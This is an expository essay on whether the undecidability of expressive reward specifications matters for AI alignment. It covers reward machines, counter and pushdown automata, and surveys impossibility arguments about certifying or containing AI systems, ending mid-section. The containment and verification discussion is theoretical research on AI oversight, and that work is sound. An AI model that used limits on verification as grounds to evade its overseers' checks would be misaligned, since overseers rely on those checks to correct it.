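# Does the undecidability of expressive reward specifications matter for AI alignment in practice?

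## Reward specifications, reward machines and undecidability

A reward specification is an automaton, formula or program that formally describes how much reward an artificial agent earns for each course of events. If the specification language is simple enough, an algorithm can answer the usual questions about it. If the language can express counting, memory and computation, some of those questions are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case. The question is whether undecidability matters in practice for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend.

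### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is a way of training an agent by trial and error. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent chooses an action, the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that the agent does not know beforehand, and the agent receives a number, the reward. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of choosing each action. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return,

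r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes late rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps late adds about 0.35 to the return.

Somebody has to program the reward, even for a robot that acts in the real world, as Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward Machines*. In the standard model, the reward can depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. Many ordinary tasks cannot be specified this way. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses a common test environment, an office drawn as a 12-by-9 grid, in which the agent gets a reward of 1 for going to the coffee machine and then to the office. An agent that steps into the office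 from a given square should get 1 if it has already visited the coffee machine and 0 if it has not. Its positions before and after the step are the same in both cases, so a rule based only on those positions cannot assign both rewards correctly. Rewards that depend on history in this way are called non-Markovian.

A programmer could patch the problem for the coffee task by adding "has coffee" to the state description, but each new task would need its own patch.

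### Reward machines

Toro Icarte and three co-authors proposed a systematic version of the patch in 2018. A reward machine is a finite-state automaton that reads events and pays out rewards. It has a finite set U of states, one of which is the starting state, and usually some terminal states that end the task. A transition function fixes which state comes next, given the present state and the events that have just occurred, and a reward function fixes the payment. (In the most general definition the machine puts out a whole reward function at each step; the simpler version, which puts out a number, is enough here.)

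The coffee task needs two non-terminal states, u₀ for "no coffee yet" and u₁ for "has coffee". Suppose the agent starts beside the coffee machine, steps left onto it, steps back and walks down two squares into the office. The sequence of events, called the trace, is nothing, coffee, nothing, nothing, office. The trace is the reward machine's only input. The reward machine stays in u₀ on the first empty entry, moves to u₁ on "coffee", stays there for the next two entries, and on "office" moves to a terminal state and gives a reward of 1. If the agent had walked straight to the office, the reward machine would still have been in u₀ and would have given no reward.

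How much information a reward machine has to store depends on the task. In a mining example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), the agent finds equipment, then either gold or platinum, and receives its reward only when it reaches a marketplace, with 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum. The machine needs separate states for the two metals because the later reward depends on which one the agent found, but it doesn't need to store the agent's route.

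A labelling function takes a step of the environment (the old state, the action and the new state) and returns the set of events that occurred in it. Reward machines depend on this function, and *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) stresses that the environment has to output the high-level events through an explicit one. The function also discards most of the detail in the environment. In the definition in *RM-VLM* (2026), which builds reward machines from task descriptions in natural language, there are far fewer possible combinations of events than states of the environment. This makes reward machines compact, but it also means that the labels have to preserve whatever the reward depends on.

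The labelling function is trivial for a drawn office, but for a robot with a camera it may be an image classifier that makes mistakes. Parac and colleagues note that most methods for learning reward machines from experience assume that events are detected perfectly, and learn the wrong machine when they are not. Their own method uses the agent's degree of belief that an event has occurred.

A reward machine turns the history-dependent problem back into an ordinary one. The agent bases its choice on the pair (s, u), where s is the environment state and u is the machine's current state. In the office, 108 positions and two working states of the machine give 216 pairs. "In the doorway with coffee" and "in the doorway without coffee" are different situations, and the reward for a step depends only on the current pair and what happens next. Toro Icarte and colleagues state that any policy earns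 the same expected discounted return in the paired problem as in the original problem with its reward machine. Standard learning algorithms therefore apply unchanged. Alechina and Logan, in *Lecture 2*, add that an algorithm guaranteed to converge to an optimal policy on ordinary problems will also do so here.

The agent has to see the machine's state. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) compares agents that can and cannot see it, on a grid of letters that they had to visit in a set order. An older system, RMLGym, hid the reward monitor's state. Stepping onto the letter C was then sometimes progress and sometimes failure, and the agent could not see why. It never learned the task reliably over 1,000 training episodes. Agents that could see the monitor's state did learn it, with or without extra rewards for intermediate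 steps.

### The robot and the tools

Suppose a robot takes some number N of tools out of a cabinet, one at a time, does its job, puts tools back one at a time, and shuts the cabinet. The designers want it to return exactly as many tools as it took, so they give a reward of 1 when the cabinet shuts if N is at least 1 and the robot has returned N tools, and 0 otherwise. The labelling function marks three events: take, return and shut.

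Suppose that the cabinet holds three tools. A reward machine can then keep the count in its states. While the robot is taking tools, the machine needs a state for each number that may be out: none, one, two or three. Once the robot has started putting tools back, the machine needs separate states for two, one and none out, because another "take" would now break the rules. That makes seven working states, plus one terminal state for success and one for failure. This is what happens when the robot takes two tools and returns both:

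| Event | Machine's state after the event | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| take | taking, one out | 0 |
| take | taking, two out | 0 |
| return | returning, one out | 0 |
| return | returning, none out | 0 |
| shut | success | 1 |

The same construction works for any limit. A cabinet of K tools needs 2K + 1 working states. For a thousand tools, that is 2,001 states, which are tedious to write by hand but easy to generate with a program.

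No reward machine works for every N, because a reward machine has a finite number of states. Suppose a machine has 2,001 states, and consider its state after the robot has taken one tool, two tools, and so on up to 2,002. There are more counts than states, so two different counts, say 40 and 1,500, must leave the machine in the same state. From then on, it gives the same rewards for the same actions in both cases. If the robot took 40 tools, returns 40 and shuts the cabinet, the correct reward is 1. A machine that gives this reward also gives 1 to a robot that took 1,500 tools, returned 40 and kept 1,460. The same argument applies to any finite number of states.

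The set of traces with N events of one kind followed by N of another is the textbook example of a non-regular language, one that no machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise. Toro Icarte and colleagues explain that their reward machines can separate histories that regular expressions can separate, but cannot count how often the agent has reached a state. Donnelly and colleagues note that one can build a reward machine for any single value of N, but not one that works for all values. They propose instead a specification that stores a number, which goes up with each event of the first kind and down with each of the second.

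Other researchers extend the reward machine itself. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters, and *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a stack. Tools can still analyze a machine with one counter. With two or more, the machine can simulate any computer program, so no algorithm can answer every question about its behavior.

Any real cabinet holds a fixed number of tools, so a large enough finite machine exists for it. But the designers cannot use this language to write a single specification that is right for every cabinet.

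### What undecidable means

A decision problem is a class of yes-or-no questions, such as "is n prime?" for every whole number n. It is decidable if a single algorithm halts with the right answer to every question in the class, and undecidable if no such algorithm exists.

The best-known undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run for ever. The proof assumes that a perfect checker exists and derives a contradiction. A programmer could write a program g that runs the checker on g itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker answers "halts", g goes into an endless loop, and if it answers "runs for ever", g stops. Either way the checker is wrong about g, which contradicts the assumption that it is perfect. The argument doesn't depend on how the checker works, so faster hardware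 or a cleverer method does not get round it.

A problem is semi-decidable if an algorithm can confirm every yes answer but may run forever when the answer is no. Although undecidable, the halting problem is semi-decidable, because we can run the program and wait for it to halt. If it does, we can answer yes, but if it never halts, we will wait forever without being able to conclude that the answer is no.

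In the tool cabinet example, suppose the reward is a program known to return an amount for every finite trace, and the question is whether it ever rewards a robot that has kept a tool. An algorithm can go through all traces in order of length, compute the reward of each and compare the number of tools taken with the number returned. This search will eventually find a trace in which the robot is rewarded despite keeping a tool if one exists, but will run forever if none does.

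Halting is one of many undecidable properties of programs. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. This applies to "returns the square of its input" and, if rewards can be arbitrary programs, to "never rewards a robot that has kept a tool". The theorem doesn't cover properties of how a program runs, some of which are decidable. For example, an algorithm can decide whether a program halts within ten steps by running it for ten steps.

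Both results concern a single algorithm that has to be right about a whole class of cases, including the worst. *What does "Undecidable" mean, anyway*, an explainer for programmers, points out that people can tell whether many programs will halt without running them, and can describe whole families of programs that are certain to halt, although the halting problem is often taken to rule this out. For a particular reward program, the question "does it ever reward a robot that has kept a tool?" has a yes or no answer, and somebody may well find a proof. Undecidability means that no fixed procedure is guaranteed to find the answer every time. In practice, according to the explainer, finding out takes time and mental effort, and the effort may fail.

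Decidability doesn't guarantee a fast algorithm. A memory of a million on-off switches is finite, so an algorithm can in principle answer questions about it, but the memory has 2^1,000,000 possible configurations, too many to check one by one.

### Scoring a trace, checking a specification, judging a match with intent

Arguments about undecidable rewards easily run together three tasks that differ a great deal in difficulty.

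Scoring a trace means computing the reward for one finite sequence of events. For the three-tool machine and the trace in the table, this takes five look-ups. A machine with a counter needs five look-ups plus some addition and subtraction. An ordinary learning algorithm only needs the reward specification to score traces, so a robot can train on a specification even if many general questions about it are undecidable. However, if the specification can be any program, it may never return an amount for some traces. Designers can avoid this by using only programs guaranteed to return an amount after each event.

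Checking a specification means establishing something about every trace it could read. For example, an algorithm can check whether the three-tool machine ever rewards a robot that never returns anything. It removes every transition marked "return" and looks for a remaining path from the start to the reward. There is none, and the search is quick because the machine has only nine states, even though it covers an unlimited number of traces. When the specification is an arbitrary program, there is no such finite diagram to search, and Rice's theorem applies. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) draws a similar distinction for software in general. Tests cover finitely many inputs and runtime checks cover the executions that occur, while a proof covers every possible input. For rewards, tests and runtime checks amount to scoring traces one at a time. Undecidability is an obstacle for anyone who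 wants an algorithm that always produces a proof.

Checking what a specification rewards is different from judging whether it matches what people want. If the robot takes two good wrenches and returns one good wrench and one broken one, the numbers agree and the machine gives a reward of 1, but whoever runs the tool room is unhappy. Checking the specification would only have confirmed that it rewards equal numbers, as its designers wrote. Lahiri gives a programming example, a request to remove duplicates from a list. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one person expects 1, 2, 3, 4, while another expects 1, 3, 4, with both copies of 2 removed. A program can meet either reading perfectly, and Lahiri holds that the user is the only authority on which specification is correct.

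Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, state the same point mathematically. They treat a user's intent as the set of all programs that the user would accept. As long as this set exists only in the user's head, nobody can compute whether a program belongs to it or formally guarantee that the program is correct. They propose putting a formal specification in between, in a language close enough to ordinary English that the user can read and confirm it. They expect even a confirmed specification to be looser than the intent, because people leave things out. For example, someone who asks for "a file at /some/path" has not mentioned its contents, owner or permissions.

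"Certifying that a reward matches the designers' intent" is thus a formal problem only once the intent is written down. Suppose the tool room's staff write that each tool taken must itself be returned, undamaged. Whether the reward specification agrees with that statement on every trace may be decidable or undecidable, depending on the languages in which the two are written. But the events take, return and shut don't record which tool came back or in what condition, so no machine that reads only those events, however powerful, could assign rewards according to the staff's rule. The designers would have to change the labelling function before decidability mattered.

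## Which questions about a reward have no general algorithm

A single specification can cover tool cabinets of every size if it has one counter, but once it has a second, some basic questions about rewards have no general algorithm.

### A reward machine with counters

Bester and colleagues define a counting reward automaton as a reward machine with a fixed number of counters. Each counter holds a whole number that starts at zero and never drops below it. The automaton's states, called control states, work as in an ordinary reward machine.

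Three things determine what happens at each step of the environment: the control state u, the set of events σ that the labelling function returns, and a zero test on each counter. The zero test gives 0 if the counter stands at zero and 1 if it holds anything else, so it does not tell 3 from 300. If c is the list of counter values and Z(c) the list of test results, then

(u′, m) = δ(u, σ, Z(c)),  c′ = c + m,  r = λ(u, σ, Z(c))

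where u′ is the next control state, m lists the amounts to add to the counters (negative amounts subtract) and r is the payout. The functions δ and λ are finite tables that the designers write down in advance.

For the robot and the tools, one counter and two working states are enough:

| Control state | Event | Counter | Next state | Change to counter | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| taking | take | any value | taking | +1 | 0 |
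| taking | return | above zero | returning | −1 | 0 |
| returning | return | above zero | returning | −1 | 0 |
| returning | shut | zero | success | 0 | 1 |

A step without any event changes nothing, and every combination missing from the table leads to failure with a reward of 0.

Suppose the robot takes two tools, returns both and shuts the cabinet. The counter goes to 1, then 2, then back to 1 and 0. When the cabinet shuts, the automaton is in "returning" with its counter at zero, so it gives a reward of 1. If the robot instead takes 1,500 tools and returns 40, the counter is at 1,460 when the cabinet shuts. The zero test gives 1, no row of the table applies, and the robot gets no reward. The same four rows work for any number of tools.

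Ordinary tasks can require two counters. In one of Bester and colleagues' test tasks, an agent in an office collects all the mail, makes one coffee for each person who has mail, and delivers both. The amount of mail varies between attempts, so the automaton has to count both letters and coffees. Their automaton has two counters and three working states.

### Two counters are enough for any program

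A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a finite control that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time. In *Counter Machines and Counter Languages*, Fischer, Meyer and Rosenberg credit Marvin Minsky with proving that counter machines can compute anything a Turing machine can.

Fischer and colleagues describe how to replace the tape with three counters. If the machine uses ten symbols, numbered 0 to 9, the symbols to the left of the current cell form a decimal number, with the nearest symbol as the last digit. The first counter holds this number, which is 407 if the symbols are 4, 0 and 7. The second counter holds the symbols on the right in the same way. To write a 2 in the current cell and move right, the machine multiplies the first counter by ten and adds 2, which gives 4,072. It then divides the second counter by ten, and the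 remainder is the symbol in the new cell. The third counter is scratch space for this arithmetic. To multiply a counter by ten, the machine repeatedly subtracts 1 from it and adds 10 to the scratch counter, until it reaches zero.

Minsky then packs three counters into one. If they hold a, b and c, the single counter holds 2^a × 3^b × 5^c. The values 3, 1 and 0 become 8 × 3 × 1 = 24. Adding 1 to the first value doubles the packed number to 48. To test whether the second value is zero, the machine checks whether the packed number is divisible by 3. This arithmetic needs a second counter as scratch space.

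A two-counter program needs only two kinds of instruction, which *Opacity problems in multi-energy timed automata* (2025) sets out as follows:

1. In state q, add 1 to a counter and go to state q′.
2. In state q, if a counter is zero, go to state q′. Otherwise subtract 1 from it and go to state q″.

Both counters start at zero, and the question is whether the program ever reaches a particular state called "halt". No algorithm can answer this for every two-counter program, because such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem for all programs. *The Universal Fragment of Presburger Arithmetic with Unary Uninterpreted Predicates is Undecidable* (2017) states the same result for programs that start with their input in the counters. The version that starts at zero is more convenient here because a counting reward automaton also starts with its counters at zero.

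The imitation can be extremely slow. Fischer and colleagues prove that a counter machine needs exponentially many steps for some inputs that a Turing machine handles in one step per symbol. The slowdown doesn't affect the result, because the halting problem is only about whether a program ever stops, however long it takes.

### Turning a program into a reward

Any two-counter program P can be turned into a reward, which I'll describe without assuming anything about whether P halts. 

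The resulting automaton R has two counters and one control state for each state of P, with "halt" as its terminal state. At every step of the environment, R carries out one instruction of P, whatever the robot does or events occur. It gives a reward of 1 on the step that reaches "halt" and 0 on every other step.

Here is a small program that uses only one of its counters, A:

- q₀: add 1 to A and go to q₁.
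- q₁: add 1 to A and go to q₂.
- q₂: if A is zero, halt. Otherwise subtract 1 from A and go to q₂.

The reward built from it behaves like this:

| Step | State before the step | A after the step | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | q₀ | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | q₁ | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | q₂ | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | q₂ | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | q₂ | 0 | 1 |

Every trace of at least five steps earns a reward. If the last instruction ended with "go to q₁" instead of "go to q₂", A would alternate between 2 and 1 forever and no trace would earn a reward. The proof is short, since A is always 2 when the program reaches q₂.

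Other programs are much harder to analyze. A perfect number, such as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3, equals the sum of its smaller divisors. A two-counter program can go through the odd numbers in order and halt at the first perfect one. The robot can earn the corresponding reward only if an odd perfect number exists, so determining from the rules whether the reward is obtainable would answer a centuries-old question in number theory.

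If P halts after T steps, every trace of at least T steps earns 1. If P never halts, every trace earns 0. Suppose an algorithm could decide, for every two-counter reward, whether any trace can earn more than 0. A programmer could then find out whether P halts by mechanically writing down R and running the algorithm on it. Since no algorithm solves the halting problem, no algorithm can decide for every two-counter reward whether it is obtainable.

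### Comparing rewards and ruling out forbidden events

R is a strange reward because the robot's behaviour doesn't affect it, but the same construction can be part of a reward that looks sensible. Suppose the labelling function also marks "drop" when the robot drops a tool, and the designers want a drop to count as failure. They can add this rule to the one-counter automaton above. Call the result the standard reward.

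A hybrid reward with two counters follows the same rules as the standard reward unless the first event is "drop", so the two pay the same on every trace that starts with "take". On traces that start with "drop", the standard reward pays nothing, while the hybrid runs P, one instruction per step, and pays 1 if P halts.

The two rewards therefore give the same value on every trace exactly when P never halts, so no algorithm can decide whether any two specifications always give the same value. This holds even when one of the specifications is fixed. The standard reward is short, correct and easy to understand, but no algorithm can check every two-counter reward against it.

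The hybrid also shows that no algorithm can decide, for every two-counter reward, whether all rewarded traces avoid a forbidden event. A rewarded trace containing "drop" exists exactly when P halts, so such an algorithm would solve the halting problem.

A single trace is still easy to score. Both R and the hybrid take one step per input symbol, which Fischer and colleagues call working in "real time". They also need little memory, since the value of a counter that changes by at most 1 per step fits in 20 binary digits after a million steps.

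Bester and colleagues' formal definition also allows silent moves, in which the automaton changes state without reading any input, although their text describes one transition per interaction with the environment. With unlimited silent moves, an automaton could run forever between two events and never return the reward for a trace. Forbidding silent moves would make every trace easy to score, but all three questions would remain undecidable because the proofs above use no silent moves.

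### Finding a mismatch and excluding one

If two real-time rewards differ, a search through all traces in order of length will eventually find one on which they differ. The same search would find a trace in which a robot that kept a tool is rewarded, if one exists. The search is slow, though. With four kinds of event and at most one event per step, each step has five possibilities, including no event, so there are 9,765,625 traces of length ten.

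If the rewards always agree, the search for a mismatch never stops, and no other method can confirm agreement in every case. Suppose one could, even if it ran forever when the rewards differed. A programmer could then alternate its steps with those of the search. One of the two would always stop, so the comparison would be decidable, which it is not. Whether the rewards differ is therefore semi-decidable, but whether they always agree is not.

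Designers also cannot compute, from the size of two specifications, how long a trace they need to check to find any mismatch. If an algorithm could compute such a length, checking all traces up to it would decide whether the specifications match, which no algorithm can do in general. So for any formula that computes a limit from size, some pairs of specifications differ only on traces longer than that limit.

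An automaton can still run both specifications side by side, using the counters of both, and raise an alarm when their payouts differ. Fischer and colleagues prove a related result for real-time counter machines that accept or reject inputs. For any two such machines, there are others that accept the inputs both accept, those either accepts, or those one of them rejects. Designers can thus build this alarm and leave it running while the robot works, but they have no algorithm that always determines whether it could ever go off.

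### What remains decidable with one stack

A pushdown automaton is more expressive than a machine with only finite memory. It adds one stack, a pile of symbols from which it can read and remove only the top one. It is deterministic if each situation allows only one next move. A counter is a stack with only one kind of symbol. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* builds rewards on deterministic pushdown automata and places these automata strictly above machines with one counter and strictly below machines with two in expressive power.

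An algorithm can decide whether a pushdown automaton accepts any input. *Visibly Pushdown Languages* (Alur and Madhusudan, 2005) gives a running time that grows with the cube of the number of states. When the automaton specifies a reward, the algorithm determines whether any trace can earn it.

Checking whether two deterministic pushdown automata accept the same language is much harder, but it is possible. *Dividing Line between Decidable PDA's and Undecidable Ones* (2014) recounts that the problem stayed open for 30 years until Sénizergues proved it decidable, and *A Short Decidability Proof for DPDA Language Equivalence via First-Order Grammars* (2010) gives a shorter proof. The problem is undecidable for nondeterministic pushdown automata.

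These results concern machines that accept or reject, whereas rewards come in different amounts. We can convert a reward specification into such a machine by building an automaton that reads a sequence of events, each paired with an amount, and accepts only if every amount is what the specification gives for that event. If two specifications give rewards only when they read an event, they always give the same rewards exactly when their automata accept the same sequences.

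Designers often want something weaker than a perfect match. They may have a rule that describes acceptable behaviour and want to know whether the reward is ever given for anything outside it. This is the inclusion problem, which is to decide whether one specification rewards only traces that the other also rewards. Löding (2014) notes in *Decision Problems for Deterministic Pushdown Automata on Infinite Words* that inclusion is undecidable for deterministic pushdown automata, even though equivalence is decidable. Checking inclusion in both directions would decide equivalence, but an algorithm for equivalence need not decide inclusion.

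One can see why by splitting a two-counter program between two automata with one counter each. A trace is a proposed run of the program that lists each instruction and the result of each zero test. Automaton A checks that the instructions come in a permitted order and that the listed zero-test results for the first counter are correct. Automaton B does the same for the second counter. Each gives a reward of 1 if the trace reaches "halt" and passes its checks. A trace that gets a reward from both is a real halting run of the program.

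Let B′ be an automaton that rewards exactly the traces that B does not. The program halts if and only if A and B reward some trace in common, which happens exactly when A rewards a trace that B′ does not. An algorithm for inclusion would therefore solve the halting problem, even though each of these automata has at most one counter.

Inclusion becomes decidable again if a finite automaton can express the rule. "No drops" needs only two states, one for "no drop so far" and one for "drop". Alur and Madhusudan describe how a program checker handles such a rule by building a finite automaton for violations, running it alongside the pushdown automaton and testing whether the combination accepts anything. The combination still has only one stack, so the test always finishes. *Input-Driven Double-Head Pushdown Automata* (2017) finds the same contrast for machines that read their input from both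 ends. Inclusion between two such machines is not even semi-decidable, but inclusion in a regular language is decidable.

### Stacks that move together

The automata A and B above cause trouble because their counters go up and down on different events. Alur and Madhusudan's visibly pushdown automata prevent this by dividing the events into three groups in advance. Events in one group always add a symbol to the stack, events in another always remove one, and the rest leave the stack unchanged. Two automata that use the same division always have stacks of the same height, so a single automaton with one stack can run both. To decide inclusion, an algorithm reverses the verdicts of the rule's automaton, runs it together with the reward's automaton, and checks whether the combination accepts any trace.

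Tool return fits this pattern. "Take" adds a symbol to the stack, "return" removes one, and "shut" leaves the stack unchanged. The automaton adds a special symbol for the first tool taken and an ordinary one for each later tool. When it removes the special symbol, all the tools are back. *Complexity of Input-Driven Pushdown Automata* (Okhotin and Salomaa, 2014) uses the same technique in an example.

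The restriction does exclude some simple tasks. Suppose the robot may bring tools to the cabinet before it takes any out, and only the totals must match at the end. Alur and Madhusudan point out that no division of the events lets a visibly pushdown automaton recognise sequences with equal numbers of two events in any order. An automaton with one counter can recognise them if its control state records whether the robot has taken more tools than it has brought or the reverse.

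Okhotin and Salomaa report that testing equivalence and inclusion takes polynomial time for deterministic visibly pushdown automata, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Both problems can take exponential time for nondeterministic ones. *Equivalence Problems for Tree Transducers* (2014) reports a polynomial-time equivalence test for deterministic visibly pushdown machines that produce output as they read, and these are closer to what a reward specification does.

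The table shows which questions an algorithm can always answer. It assumes deterministic specifications, two counters working in real time and, for the visibly pushdown row, the same division of events on both sides.

| Specification language | What does one trace earn? | Can any trace earn a reward? | Do two specifications always pay the same? | Does one reward only traces that the other rewards? |
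|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite automata | Yes; Bester and colleagues | Yes; Alur and Madhusudan | Yes; Löding | Yes; Löding |
| Visibly pushdown | Yes; Okhotin and Salomaa | Yes; Okhotin and Salomaa | Yes; Okhotin and Salomaa | Yes; Okhotin and Salomaa |
| Deterministic pushdown | Yes; Okhotin and Salomaa | Yes; Alur and Madhusudan | Yes; Löding | No; Löding |
| Two counters | Yes; Fischer and colleagues | No; reduction from halting in *Opacity problems in multi-energy timed automata* | No; reduction from halting in *Opacity problems in multi-energy timed automata* | No; reduction from halting in *Opacity problems in multi-energy timed automata* |

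The Runtime Monitoring Language, which Donnelly and colleagues use to write rewards, has no row because they leave its decidability open. Their specifications can count up and down and branch on whether the count is above zero. If one specification can keep two such counts and update them independently, it can imitate a two-counter program, and the undecidability results above would apply.

These questions concern only the specification, but questions about what an agent can earn in a particular environment can also be undecidable, even when the reward is very simple. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) considers environments in which the agent cannot see the state and receives the same observation at every step. In one version, the agent gets a fixed reward for entering a set of target states and nothing otherwise. The proof turns a two-counter program into such an environment.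 An algorithm that could decide whether the agent's expected reward can exceed a fixed threshold would therefore solve the halting problem. A finite reward machine could specify this reward, so the undecidability comes from the environment, whose state is hidden.

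## The case that undecidability rules out certifying a reward

Several researchers argue that no general procedure can certify that an expressive AI system is aligned, however good the tools become. The broadest version of this argument is in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), which holds that the expressive power that makes a system general also makes it impossible to certify.

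Nearly all of this literature is about AI systems, not rewards. To apply it to rewards, we have to substitute the reward program for the AI program. This works when a theorem covers arbitrary programs, because a reward specification with two counters can simulate any program. Bester and colleagues intended their automata to cover every reward whose dependence on history can be described by a formal grammar, even an unrestricted one. After the substitution, "harm" means breaking a written rule about rewards, such as "never reward a robot that has kept a tool". I'll call a reward that breaks this rule a forbidden reward.

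*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives a result that applies directly to objectives for scoring policies. It considers two possible worlds that differ in one hidden bit, and an objective that scores a policy higher for revealing the bit at the start than for always waiting. A policy can wait while it simulates some program a little at a time, and do something else only if the program halts. Under mild conditions on the objective, an algorithm that could compute every computable policy's score to any accuracy would solve the halting problem. Finite simulations may still give lower bounds on a score that keep improving.

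### Deciding whether a program does harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, suppose that an algorithm could decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program on that input harms humans. They then describe a program, HaltHarm, that takes any program T and input I, runs T on I in isolation, and then carries out a harmful action. HaltHarm does harm exactly when T halts on I, so the supposed algorithm would solve the halting problem.

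The hybrid reward uses this construction, with giving a forbidden reward as the harmful action. The construction requires only that the reward language can run arbitrary programs and can give the forbidden reward.

The theorem covers all programs and inputs, but the paper's title refers to one machine. Alfonseca and colleagues connect the two by assuming that a superintelligent program must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, which is a single machine that runs any program it receives as input, and that the state of the world includes all such inputs. The program then stays fixed and only the input varies, which is a legitimate way to get an undecidable problem from one program. But what the program does with the one input it actually receives is still a single question, which somebody may be able to answer.

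Undecidability can also arise for a single reward specification. Suppose the robot's opening events can encode a program of any length, and the specification then runs that program a little at each step and gives a forbidden reward if the program halts. No algorithm can decide for every possible opening whether a forbidden reward can follow, even though the specification is fixed. The argument applies to a particular specification only if that specification can interpret programs. The one-counter tool reward cannot, because it only counts the opening events.

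*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objects that engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Alfonseca and colleagues had considered a similar objection. They accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling, but think a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change cannot be restricted in that way. They also concede that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee and are confident, for all practical purposes, that nothing terrible will happen. They doubt this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence, and at best they expect an error rate that can be made arbitrarily small but never zero.

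### What every rulebook leaves out

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines a gatekeeper who decides from the code alone whether a program may run. The gatekeeper knows exactly what is forbidden, has unlimited time, and need only support each approval with a certificate that a machine can check in finite time. The theorem covers all programs in a language that can express any computation.

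For a rule of the form "never do this", such as "never make a forbidden payment", a certificate can confirm every violation, but no rulebook can certify every program that complies. The search through traces gave the same result for two-counter rewards. Pérez-Acle adds that for some other rules, no rulebook is complete for either compliance or violations. Suppose the designers also demand that a robot which returns all N tools eventually gets paid, for every N, with no deadline. Payments for every N up to 1,000 don't show what happens at 1,001, and a robot that hasn't been paid yet might still be paid later. No rulebook can cover exactly the rewards that meet this demand, or exactly those that fail it.

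The theorem also shows how large the smallest gaps are. A standard theorem lets programs refer to their own code. So, given any sound rulebook for "never make a forbidden payment", a programmer can write a reward that searches for its own certificate under that rulebook and makes a forbidden payment only if it finds one. If the rulebook certified this reward, the reward would find the certificate and make the payment, and the rulebook would be unsound. Since the rulebook is sound, no certificate exists and the search never ends, so the reward never makes the payment and is a safe reward that the rulebook omits.

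Such a program is longer than the rulebook's verifier by only a constant. Pérez-Acle built one against each of four simple certifiers, which ranged from 64 to 409 characters, and the extra code was under 950 characters each time. Adding the omitted program to the rulebook as a special case doesn't solve the problem, because the new rulebook omits another program.

A time limit makes the question decidable, but it can still be slow to answer. As in the proof for the halting problem, a program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so a checker that answers well before the limit is wrong about that program. Any checker that is always right must therefore spend roughly the whole limit on some program, which can be very short. Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, each against a program written to defeat it. The checker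 that simulated the program for the full limit was right every time, and the seven faster ones were wrong every time.

These programs are built to cause trouble, and Pérez-Acle describes the obstruction as adversarial rather than typical. When Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% were unsafe, and a 128-step test caught every program known to be unsafe. Pérez-Acle does not claim that deployed agents fail.

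A gatekeeper can also do its job without classifying every program. It only needs a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. For example, a tool room that only needs rewards written on one approved template can admit all of those and reject the rest.

### True statements that a fixed proof system misses

Hasan (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from information theory in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record will print it.

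Hasan lets x stand for a single interaction: an input, the system's output and the policy that the output should satisfy. P(x) means that the output does satisfy the policy. The theorem takes one fixed, sound proof system and says that, for every large enough n, the system cannot prove

P(x) and K(x) > n

for any x at all. Suppose it could. A program could then go through all proofs in order, stop at the first one that proves such a statement, and print the x in it. This program needs to contain only the rules of the proof system and the number n, which takes a constant plus roughly log n bits. For large n that is shorter than n bits, so K(x) is not greater than n after all, and the sound system has proved something false.

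Hasan concludes from this that no such system can certify all compliant instances above any given complexity. That doesn't follow, because the theorem excludes proofs that an instance is both compliant *and* complex, and the difficulty lies in proving that it is complex. The policy "the first event is not a drop" is a counterexample. A fixed share of the traces of each length satisfies it, which meets Hasan's condition that compliant instances be plentiful. Any reasonable proof system can prove compliance for all of those traces by checking the first event, however random the later events are.

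A related claim about rewards does hold, but for a different reason. Every sound proof system fails to prove some true statements of the form "this two-counter reward never makes a forbidden payment". If a system proved them all, searching its proofs in order would confirm compliance for every two-counter reward that complies, and no method can do that. The claim is about infinitely many reward specifications, not single traces, and it doesn't show that any ordinary reward is among the cases a given system misses. A stronger proof system may also prove what a weaker one can't.

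Hasan's remedy is to supply a proof with each output, so that the checker only has to verify a proof rather than find one.

### Sound, complete and fast

Designers need to know whether a system is aligned before they deploy it. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that no checker can be sound, complete, and tractable at once. A sound checker never approves a misaligned system, a complete checker approves every aligned one, and a tractable checker has a running time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the system's size. Agarwal gives two separate reasons for this claim.

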